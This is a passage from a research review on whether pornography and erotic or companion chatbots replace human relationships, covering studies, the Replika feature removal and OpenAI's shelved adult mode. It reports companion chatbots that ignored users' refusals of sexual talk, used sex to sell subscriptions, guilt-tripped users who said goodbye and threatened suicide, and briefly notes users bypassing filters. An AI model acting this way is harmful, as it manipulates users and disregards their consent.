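| Ordinary regression | No | −7 points |
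| Probit | No | −8 points |
| Bivariate probit | Yes | −63 points |
| Instrumental variable probit | Yes | −123 points |
| Two-stage least squares | Yes | −532 points |

The probit figures describe a small change around the average, so they don't directly compare viewers with non-viewers. The last figure does, but it is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100 percentage points.

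City size is a poor instrument for two reasons. People in cities may marry later for reasons unrelated to pornography, such as jobs or housing costs. City size also barely predicts who watches pornography. Economists usually want the F statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, to exceed 10. Malcolm and Naufal report 12.1, but this seems to be the figure for the whole regression, including age and the other controls. Their coefficient and standard error for city size imply an F statistic of about 3.3 for city size alone.

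A weak instrument greatly magnifies any error. Each step towards the countryside on a ten-point scale lowered pornography viewing by only 0.4 percentage points. If marriage rises by about 2.1 percentage points per step for any reason, dividing 2.1 by 0.4 gives 5.25, an apparent effect of more than 500 percentage points.

Malcolm and Naufal argue that viewing pornography probably reduces marriage, though they don't claim to know by how much. They base this partly on the different results for other kinds of website. In the bivariate probit analysis, the estimated effect on marriage was −63 points for pornography, −59 for financial news, general news and sport, and +54 for religious sites. They emphasise that pornography had the largest negative effect and religion a positive one. But few people would read financial news as a substitute for marriage, so an estimate of −59 for it suggests that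 the method is picking up something else. The result for religious sites looks like selection, since devout men are more likely both to visit them and to marry.

The study also counted men who lived with a girlfriend as unmarried, so even a sound estimate would measure marriage, and only indirectly whether men had partners.

Perry and Longest's *Does Pornography Use Reduce Marriage Entry During Early Adulthood?* had better data, because it followed young Americans over time. The men who watched the most pornography were about as likely to marry as men who watched none, and less likely than moderate viewers. If pornography replaced wives, we would expect non-viewers to marry most and the heaviest viewers to marry least. Among women, pornography use was not linked to marriage. Moderate viewing probably doesn't help men find wives, but men who watch no pornography may be unusual in other ways,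 such as having little interest in sex.

In *Use of pornography among single men is linked to an increased desire*, Ellwood (2020) reports a study by Perry in which single men who used more pornography were keener to marry. This is the opposite of what a common argument for substitution predicts, which is that men offer commitment partly in exchange for sex, so easy alternatives weaken their reason to marry. The men may have been watching pornography because they lacked the partner they wanted, which would make it a stopgap rather than a replacement.

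### Divorce, satisfaction and sex with a partner

Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer used another part of the General Social Survey, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. Married people who began using pornography between two interviews had an 11 percent probability of divorce by the next one, compared with 6 percent for others. For women, the figures were 16 and 6 percent. The increase for men must have been smaller, and an Institute for Family Studies commentary on the version of the study presented in 2016 reports that men's use had no significant effect.

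Perry told ElHage, an interviewer for the same institute, that the purpose of using such data was to see whether pornography use came before the break-up. That order rules out divorce as the cause of the viewing, but a failing marriage could still cause both. A wife whose husband has lost interest in her might start watching pornography a year before she files for divorce. Even if pornography use caused the whole difference, 89 percent of those who started were still married at the next interview.

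*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance*, a study of couples, offers stronger evidence of harm. It asked people's partners three times how satisfied they were with their sex life, and compared each person with themselves at other times, so stable differences such as religion couldn't produce the result. When a man's pornography use increased, his partner's satisfaction tended to fall (coefficient −0.23, confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Women's use had no clear effect. The method can't rule out changes that affect both pornography use and satisfaction, such as a new baby or a long quarrel. A man may also watch more because his partner has become unhappy with their sex life.

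*Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner?* summarises mixed research that also shows this difference between men and women. Men's solitary pornography use is mostly associated with lower commitment and intimacy, while women's is associated with greater intimacy. So large a difference is hard to explain if pornography simply replaces a partner. People's reasons for watching it, and what their partners think of that, may matter more than how often they watch.

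Pornography use is also only weakly related to how often people have sex. *Associations Between Pornography Consumption, Sexual Flexibility, and Sexual Functioning Among Austrian Adults* found a correlation between pornography use and the frequency of partnered sex of zero in women and −0.14 in men. The small link in men seems to arise because single men watch more pornography and have less partnered sex. Being in a relationship had a correlation of −0.21 with pornography use and 0.62 with partnered sex, and multiplying these gives −0.13, which is almost the entire link. Among men with the same relationship status, then, those who watched more pornography had about as much sex as those who watched less.

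Other research, cited in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, links pornography use to more sexual partners and more frequent casual sex. This counts against the idea that pornography usually replaces sex with other people. It doesn't show that pornography encourages people to find partners, because a strong sex drive would increase both pornography use and sex with other people.

### What AI users say about replacement

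The 2025 survey by Willoughby and Carroll partly supports the popular image of AI companion users as lonely single men. In the Institute for Family Studies report, 42 percent of users agreed that AI programs are easier to talk to than real people, and users were lonelier than other respondents. But the journal version, which the advocacy group Culture Reframed quotes, found that people in committed relationships were more likely to have romantic chats with AI. The link with loneliness may also be a selection effect, with lonely people more likely to start using AI companions.

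The follow-up survey by Willoughby and colleagues included only people aged 18 to 30 who already had a partner, so none of them had given up on human partners altogether. Of those who used romantic AI companions, 68 percent said they did so because it enhanced their real relationship, while 54 percent said they used AI to replace specific human relationships. At least 22 percent must have said both. This makes sense if the replaced relationship was a friendship, or if the AI took over one part of what a partner had provided, such as listening to complaints about work.

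Men were more likely than women to say that AI replaced a human relationship at least sometimes (60 percent versus 49 percent). In the main text, 60 percent of frequent users wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, though the summary gives 50 percent for users in general. The companion may have raised their expectations, or they may already have been unhappy with their partner when they started using it.

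People who often chatted with a romantic AI companion and also often role-played romantically or sexually with one had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their partners than everyone else in the sample. The researchers write in a heading that AI companions "decrease" stability, but they acknowledge that a single survey can't establish the direction of causation. Although they asked separately about explicit content and masturbation, this comparison combines romantic with sexual use, so it can't show whether the erotic part matters.

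### Well-being among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. The well-being score covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging.

People whose main reason for using the chatbots was companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This difference is about as large as the 0.47 gap between single users and those in a relationship in the same analysis. The researchers also measured companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots and from the donated chats, and both measures were associated with lower well-being.

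Overall, more intensive use went with higher well-being in the survey, but not among the people who donated chats. What users want from a chatbot may matter more than how much time they spend with it. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, the gap in well-being was wider for the heaviest users and those who shared the most about themselves.

Part of the gap probably reflects who seeks companionship. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers controlled for network size but not intensity of use, the gap was only 0.22. They also tested whether companions made up for a lack of human contact, and found no sign that a small network mattered less for people who used chatbots for companionship.

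Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68 percent of the donated sessions, so the study must include a lot of erotic or near-erotic use. But the researchers did not test whether such conversations predicted well-being. The lower scores might come from sexual chats, requests for emotional support, or neither.

### Why Reddit posts can't give a rate of replacement

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people interested in AI relationships. Only 1.1 percent of the posts, or about 17, explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI. In another 4.1 percent, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7 percent the writer was hiding the AI from a human partner.

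The overview of the results describes 72.1 percent of users as single, but that category also includes posts that don't mention a human partner. A married woman who shared a picture of her AI boyfriend without mentioning her husband would be counted as single.

The 1.1 percent is just as easy to misread, because most posts were about other things, such as pictures or software updates. Only about 6 percent of posts described a definite arrangement involving human relationships, and the 17 posts are nearly a fifth of those. Neither figure measures the share of users who have replaced a partner, since one person can write many posts and most users of AI companions never write any.

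The sample also favours happy users. Reddit's interface supplied only the top-ranked posts, and this community openly supports AI relationships. Someone who regretted leaving a partner for a chatbot would probably stop visiting. The classification adds error too, because a second language model's labels matched the first's only moderately well.

The posts show that people's experiences differ. Human relationships had improved in 3.1 percent of posts and suffered in 2.0 percent, and 4.3 percent described avoiding real relationships. One user with borderline personality disorder found that chatting with an AI left more energy for human friends. Another no longer felt attracted to real people and thought dating wasn't worth the risk of being hurt. Sexual or intimate connection was the main need in only 3.2 percent of posts, compared with 23.3 percent for romantic companionship, so these accounts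 are mostly about love rather than erotic use.

### Following users over time

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises because lonely people choose companions. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika daily for three weeks or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

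This is good evidence against a large effect in the first few weeks, but the trial could have missed smaller effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants used Replika because the researchers told them to, and someone who seeks out an AI girlfriend may respond differently. The trial tested hypotheses about loneliness, social effects and how human the chatbot seemed, not about erotic use or dating.

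Participants who wanted more connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their social lives. This finding is correlational, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to want connection.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users and to use them more for companionship. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

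The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with chatbots replaces time with people. But they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. People who already saw few others may have turned to chatbots, as the team's 2025 survey suggests. The estimated effect is also very small, since a user whose intensity was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact.

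Nearly 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones. The study also provides little evidence about erotic companions, because its main analyses had no separate measure of sexual use and only about 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

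A small average effect could hide larger, opposite effects on different users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. Interviews with 30 volunteers can't establish that as a general rule, but if it is even partly true, a companion could help users who are content and isolate those who are withdrawn.

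Studies of users also miss the effects on other people. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives a chatbot the attention they once gave a partner or friend, the partner or friend loses company. A user could truthfully report being happier while their spouse is lonelier than before.

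## What chatbots add, and what studies of erotic chatbot use have found

Most studies of AI companions and relationships don't separate sexual chats from other chats. A smaller number, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, look at sexual chats more directly. These studies show that some people feel unable to stop using erotic chatbots, and that some companions push sexual talk on users who don't want it. None shows whether using an erotic chatbot makes someone more or less likely to harm another person.

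### How a chatbot differs from pornography and paid sex

An erotic chatbot responds to one particular person, as a sex worker does, but it is nearly as cheap and private as pornography.

| | Pornography | Paid sex | Erotic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers the user | Only as a viewing history | Sometimes | Often |
| Adapts to the user's tastes | The user picks from existing material | Within the worker's limits | Produces new material on request |
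| Can start sexual talk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can refuse | No | Yes | Mainly where the company's rules require it |
| Cost of another hour | Usually nothing | High | Little or nothing |
| Involves a human performer | Usually | Yes | No |

A chatbot replies to its users, so they write half of the scene instead of only watching other people, as they would with pornography. That may make a chatbot a closer substitute for paid sex than pornography is, but it may also teach sexual scripts more effectively, because the user practises a role.

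The evidence on what chatbots add consists of users' own descriptions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of these, 23 described compulsive sexual use. One writer had developed a masturbation habit with explicit bots and remembered feeling "included", as if they were really with the character. Nobody seems to have compared how an interactive scene and a video with the same content affect people afterwards.

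Memory makes a companion more like a partner and harder to leave. This strengthens two opposing effects of using one: the user spends more evenings safely at home but gets less practice with real people. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because he brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another grew fonder of her companion as the app learned about her. The study didn't include a companion without memory for comparison.

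A chatbot's ability to adapt matters most for content progression. A pornography user who wants something more extreme can watch only what somebody has already made, but a chatbot can produce new material in seconds. Shen and colleagues call this the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. One user got a sexual interaction so unusual that it wasn't available anywhere else, and another couldn't find what they wanted on pornography sites.

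These two accounts fit either prediction. Someone with an unusual but harmless interest might satisfy it with a chatbot instead of pressing a reluctant partner, while someone with a dangerous interest might strengthen it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, argues that a customisable chatbot is more likely to reinforce its user's dispositions than to change them, because it rarely surprises the user. If so, the effect would depend heavily on the dispositions the user already had.

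The same review cites a survey in which people with more hostile sexism were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot. Hostility towards women is one of the two main risk factors in the confluence model, so erotic companions might attract an unusually high share of high-risk men. But the survey measured attitudes to robots, which are weak evidence of who would regularly use a chatbot.

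### The roles that users play

Kuznetsova assumes that the user of an AI girlfriend takes the dominant part and practises ignoring a refusal. In the most popular scenes on Character.AI, the roles are usually reversed.

Users of that site write descriptions of characters for others to chat with. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected 5.76 million of these descriptions and analysed 2,468 of them, along with 2,078 Reddit posts.

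| What the description set up | 1,468 most popular characters | 1,000 random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

When power was unequal, the character usually had more than the user, as in a story about a celebrity boss and his assistant. Violence also came more often from the character than from the user. Most of the characters were male, and Kieserman and colleagues compare the scenes to romantic fiction. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, noticed the same themes in the site's search results, where a search for "boyfriend" brought up a "Murderer Boyfriend" and an "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend" with millions of interactions each.

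Violent characters were nearly twice as common among popular characters as in the random sample. Users may prefer them, or the site may show them to more people. In either case, a taste for such stories is weak evidence of danger, since fantasies about being dominated are common.

These findings don't remove the worry about rehearsed coercion. The descriptions show how a scene begins but not what the user then does in it. Character.AI filters explicit content, and its users may differ from those of apps that sell a compliant girlfriend. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that men make up about 75 percent of users of Replika and XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot.

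A user who always plays the weaker part could also learn something harmful. Krahé and colleagues linked riskier sexual scripts to being a victim of sexual aggression as well as committing it. Nobody has tested whether role-play with a possessive character makes a user more tolerant of a possessive partner.

Some of the Character.AI users were probably teenagers. The site still allowed them when the researchers collected the descriptions in 2025, and a fifth of the popular characters were from stories set in schools. The results may therefore not apply to a service for adults.

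### Sexual talk that users didn't want

Pornography users mostly choose what they watch, but a chatbot can introduce sex into a conversation about something else. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. The researchers collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of Replika, dated between September 2017 and October 2023, and kept 35,105 negative ones of moderate length. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and the researchers read those and confirmed 800.

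| Complaint | Reviews (of 800) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot carried on after the user objected | 177 |
| It sent or asked for unwanted photos | 106 |
| It used a sexual approach to sell a subscription | 93 |
| Safety features failed | 85 |
| It became sexual very early in the conversation | 79 |

A review could appear in more than one row, and 317 had too little detail to classify. The safety failures included cases in which users had told the chatbot to stop, voted down its messages, or set it to act as a friend or brother. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

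The 800 complaints are about 0.5 percent of all the reviews collected. We can't infer from this what share of users had the experience, because most users never write a review. The method also missed some complaints, because it left out long reviews and the researchers didn't read most of the reviews that the model didn't select.

Two of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed described similar behaviour on other apps. One woman's companion turned every topic into sex, and when she objected, it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. The other woman's companion apologised when told to stop and then started again.

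In both studies, the chatbot ignored the user's refusals. The direct harm is distress to the user, which is different from the user becoming dangerous to others. A companion that resumes after the user says "no" might also give the user a wrong idea of consent. Bhat argues that it does, based on an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users in January 2025. Bhat coded 74.4 percent of them as having experienced "boundary erosion and consent confusion". One respondent had tried to set a boundary, but the character "kept pushing".

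That percentage is hard to interpret. The survey asked people directly whether any conversation had felt uncomfortable, unsafe, too realistic or emotionally confusing, which covers a wide range of experiences, and it recruited partly from a forum for people trying to quit. It also did not measure what respondents believed about consent between people.

Users also complain about too little sexual content. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, these complaints were far more common than complaints about too much, probably because Character.AI had tightened its filters. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study liked one companion app because it would make explicit pictures, and a second app because its pictures were even more explicit. A company could satisfy both groups by waiting for an adult user to ask for sexual content and stopping when told to.

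### Price and the pull to keep chatting

A long evening with a chatbot costs little or nothing, which could keep a potentially violent man at home but also makes heavy use more likely. How a company earns its money could matter more than the price. A company that charges by the message earns more when users stay longer. With a flat fee, the company has to pay for the computing behind extra messages and earns nothing from them, so it mainly wants users to renew. Both kinds of company may still want users to become attached.

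Several users described behaviour that fits these incentives. One woman said her AI boyfriend would pick arguments and block her, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay. The companions in Chen and Hiniker's study also tended to end their messages with a question. According to Knox and colleagues, an analysis found that popular companions commonly responded to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

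Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these products to hold on to their users, but their interviews and chat excerpts show only that the products often behave as if they were designed this way. In their most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman wanted to leave. But another user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come from the persona. Knox and colleagues suggest that language models could also learn to act jealous from the fiction and online forums in their training data. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same model under different business rules, which they have not yet done.

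### No performer, and limits that a company can build in

The clearest advantage of a chatbot over filmed pornography is that nobody has to perform. If a user replaces an hour of video with an hour of text, the demand for performers falls slightly, whatever happens to the user's own behaviour. Some users treat the two as alternatives, and one Reddit user quoted by Shen and colleagues described Character.AI as "a source of porn". But none of these studies measured whether users watched less pornography after they started chatting.

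The advantage is smaller when a chatbot imitates a real person. Another Reddit writer had built a bot that copied a celebrity's way of speaking and then added the celebrity's voice. The celebrity did not perform, but presumably had not agreed to be imitated.

Unlike a video, a chatbot can also apply limits while someone is using it. If a user has been chatting for six hours or keeps returning to scenes of coercion, it could suggest a break, decline a scene or end the story. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset the children who owned them, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a mate and left. An AI companion could have a similarly happy ending, though the researchers admit that attached users might object fiercely. They present their proposals as hypotheses and did not test them.

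We know more about limits on content, but the early evidence is mixed. When Character.AI tightened its filters, Reddit users shared ways to bypass them. Shen and colleagues quote one person who became frustrated with the filters, moved to an unfiltered service and developed a compulsive habit there, and another who spent a lot of time studying how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

These cases show that determined users can go elsewhere, which would weaken any limit that only one company adopts. But users who met a filter and gave up would have had little reason to post about it, so we can't estimate from these posts what proportion of users a limit stops.

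### Compulsive use

Researchers who study chatbot "addiction" usually compare users' descriptions of their experience with six signs listed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, use that changes one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. A forum post that matches these signs is not a diagnosis, and critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder.

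Of the 334 entries in Shen and colleagues' study, 197 mentioned symptoms. Preoccupation appeared in 55 percent of those 197, conflict with other activities in 32 percent and relapse in 23 percent. The researchers searched for entries using words such as "addiction", so the study can describe compulsive use but not estimate how common it is. The 23 sexual cases, 7 percent of the entries, therefore don't show what share of heavy users have a sexual problem.

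Of the six signs, tolerance matters most for escalation, and it is the only one missing from the study's table of symptoms. Its absence could mean that few people needed ever stronger material, but this is weak evidence because nobody asked the writers about tolerance, and at least one described a quick slide into what they called "degeneracy".

The sexual cases did not cluster in any of the study's three types of addiction, which centred on fictional worlds, emotional attachment and endless questions. Two motives stood out. Some users wanted to feel close as well as aroused, and others wanted to explore something they were ashamed of. One person spent 25 minutes in a doctor's waiting room playing out a scene of being tortured, enjoyed it, then felt sick with guilt and deleted the app.

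People who tried to stop had more success when they found a replacement. Cutting down or quitting helped in 13 accounts and failed in 15. Among people absorbed in fictional worlds, hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories or role-playing with people, helped in 18 of 19 accounts. This is also substitution, but with the chatbot as the thing being replaced. The numbers are small and come from people judging their own recovery.

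In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. They then used the model to assign each companion one of ten roles and to check for Griffiths' signs.

| Role | Sign | Share of that role's interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner | Use that changes mood | 38% |
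| Romantic partner | Strong attachment | 15% |
| Coach | Disruption of daily life | 25% |
| Guardian | Disruption of daily life | 19% |
| Friend | Disruption of daily life | 17% |

Surprisingly, chatbots acting as coaches and guardians were associated with more disruption than those acting as lovers. If the result is right, romance is not the feature that most often damages people's daily lives. But the study's threshold for a sign of addiction was very low. In one post, a user described sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and being left blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count that as two signs, although many people would call it a crush. The model's labels for these signs also matched human judgement only 80 percent of the time, and the study did not measure sexual content separately.

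Bhat's survey has the only figure that bears directly on whether users move towards more extreme material. Bhat placed 104 of the 344 respondents (30.2 percent) in a category for sexual role-play that had become more extreme or out of control, often in connection with past trauma. The category mixes several things, so we can't tell how many people moved towards more extreme material. Bhat also did the initial coding alone and collected no ages.

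Some respondents had used the chats to re-create a traumatic situation and feel in control of it. One said that this had made them addicted, and a user in Shen and colleagues' data described the same thing in almost the same words. The two studies may include the same person, so they may not be independent evidence. Re-enactment may not always do harm. A Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study role-played situations that had triggered earlier mental health episodes and considered this an important part of recovery.

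### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just barred the company from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Users kept their accounts and companions, but the companions no longer took part in romantic or sexual scenes. According to the paper *AI Gossip* (2025), the company later restored some of these features for paying users after a public outcry.

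This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on erotic chatbots. The users didn't choose the change, so it avoids the usual problem that people who give up an outlet differ from people who keep it. Its main weakness is that Replika's users lost the features at the same time, so there was no similar group who kept them to compare against.

Many users reacted as if somebody had died. One said it was like being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after the change. Afterwards, people wrote more about sadness, loss and mental health problems. They expressed more anger and disgust towards the company and mentioned refunds more often.

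The comparison can't show how much worse the average user felt, because upset people have more reason to post and the later posts may come from a different mix of users. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation, and they followed it with an experiment in which companion users imagined a similar change.

It is also unclear how much of the grief was about sex. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) summarises the reaction as "identity discontinuity", because some users felt that their companion had become someone else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison between the Replika change and OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which altered the chatbot's personality without removing a sexual feature. Both changes angered users, but the Replika posts contained more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental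 health. The difference may be due to the loss of intimacy, or to the fact that Replika sells a single partner for the user to shape, while many people use ChatGPT for work.

In a separate study by the same researchers, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. This suggests real attachment, but it doesn't show that they were better off with the companion, because people can also suffer when they give up something that was bad for them.

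The removal may have helped another group of users, those who complained of sexual harassment. Namvarpour and colleagues tracked the share of each month's reviews that made this complaint. It rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97 percent, apparently in December 2022, when erotic selfies became available from male avatars as well as female ones. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) The share fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features.

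If complaints rise when a company adds a feature and fall when it removes the feature, that is fairly good evidence that the feature caused them. But the size of the fall is uncertain, because complaints are measured as a share of all reviews. For example, if 30 of 1,000 reviews in a month complain of harassment, the share is 3 percent. If another 1,000 people then post angry reviews about the loss of erotic roleplay, the share drops to 1.5 percent even if the amount of harassment hasn't changed.

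The most useful data for testing substitution would have been on what users did after losing the erotic features. Some presumably moved to another chatbot, went back to pornography, paid for sex or turned to a partner, and others may have done without. If erotic chats had been replacing one of these behaviours, that behaviour should have risen after February 2023 and fallen again among the paying users who got the features back. None of the studies of the removal seems to include such data. Nor did the researchers ask whether users felt closer to harming anyone, a question Desbuleux and Fuss did put to doll owners after the German ban.

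Crime figures couldn't have filled the gap, because the affected users were spread over many countries and even a large change in their offending wouldn't have been noticeable in national totals.

*When AI Companions Disappear* examines a later case, in which AI companions vanished in China during a change in national AI regulation. It focuses on how users tried to preserve their relationships and protest together, so it is closer to the research on grief over Replika than to a test of substitution.

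### Outcomes that nobody seems to have measured

No published study of erotic chatbot use appears to have measured sexual aggression, attitudes to consent or paid sex as an outcome. *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health*, a 2021 review, noted that nobody had explored what role sexual chatbots might play in commercial sex. In early 2025, Pearson and Curtis found no reliable account even of how or why people exchanged sexual messages with AI, or of the consequences.

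Later studies have begun to examine how and why people use erotic chatbots, drawing on forum posts, app reviews, character descriptions, interviews and volunteer surveys. These sources include almost nobody who tried an erotic chatbot, found it mildly enjoyable and never mentioned it. They also lack a comparison group of similar people who don't use one. A larger sample wouldn't fix either problem. A man who had become more coercive towards his girlfriend might not have noticed, and would be unlikely to say so in a review if he had.

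The closest any of these sources comes to addressing violence is a Reddit post quoted by Shen and colleagues. Its writer, who had struggled with pornography for years, was "convinced" that endless customised content would somehow feed sexual aggression or a sexual interest in children, but the quoted post doesn't report that this had happened to the writer or anyone else.

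## What the evidence implies for rules that let adults have erotic AI

No study has shown that erotic chatbots make adults more dangerous to other people or that they prevent harm. The debate over allowing them therefore depends mostly on how to weigh adults' freedom to choose against risks to the users themselves and to minors who get past the age checks. OpenAI announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, citing adults' freedom, but encountered both kinds of risk and has still not released it.

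### OpenAI's adult mode

Users had been asking for such a mode since May 2024, when OpenAI first published its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. The company relaxed those rules in February 2025 to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The October 2025 version allowed erotica only in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asked for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model had to leave out the explicit parts.

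That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults, because the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* summarises a more practical reason he gave, which was that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health risks, but new safety tools had reduced those risks enough to relax the rules in most cases.

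After critics objected, Altman compared the plan with R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict by age, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that ChatGPT would still refuse content that harms others and would respond differently to users in a mental health crisis. Two months earlier, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which could increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals. His reported reasons did not include a claim that erotica would reduce harmful behaviour.

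OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, then said it would launch in early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. In early March, the company delayed the launch again to work on features that mattered to more users.

OpenAI's planned adult mode would have produced erotic text but no explicit pictures, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. This limit would have avoided one serious problem, fake explicit photographs of real people.

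OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on healthy uses of AI in the same week as Altman's announcement (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that all eight members opposed the adult mode when the company briefed them on it in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the adult mode. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". These warnings were predictions, since nobody had tested the product on the public. The deaths happened without an adult mode, so they are evidence about attachment and poor crisis responses more than about erotica.

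In late March 2026 OpenAI paused the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Engineers had built the models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was harder than they expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought its "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to the company's reputation.

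OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch an adult mode for ChatGPT. In September 2026, it had neither set a new launch date nor cancelled the project, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article. As of early December, it still had not launched the mode.

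### What other companies allow

xAI went much further than OpenAI. In 2025 it gave its Grok chatbot a set of companion characters, including a highly sexualised anime persona called Ani. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. Users nevertheless made fake sexual images of real people with Grok, some of them children, as the news agency AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Some regions banned the chatbot and xAI had to change it, according to TechSpot. A written rule protects nobody if the product doesn't enforce it.

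Replika, a dedicated companion app, removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and later restored some of it for paying users. A subscription keeps out some teenagers, but it isn't proof of age.

By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, in its 2025 usage policy. A ban is simpler to explain than a set of conditions, and it avoids the need for identity checks for erotica. But it gives adults who want erotic AI a reason to look elsewhere.

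### Laws on companions and age checks

The main laws on chatbots and age checks in California, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia don't ban erotic chat for adults. They mostly require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, or to keep minors away from sexual content.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, is the most detailed law on AI companions. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that it is less clear how the law applies to general-purpose chatbots.

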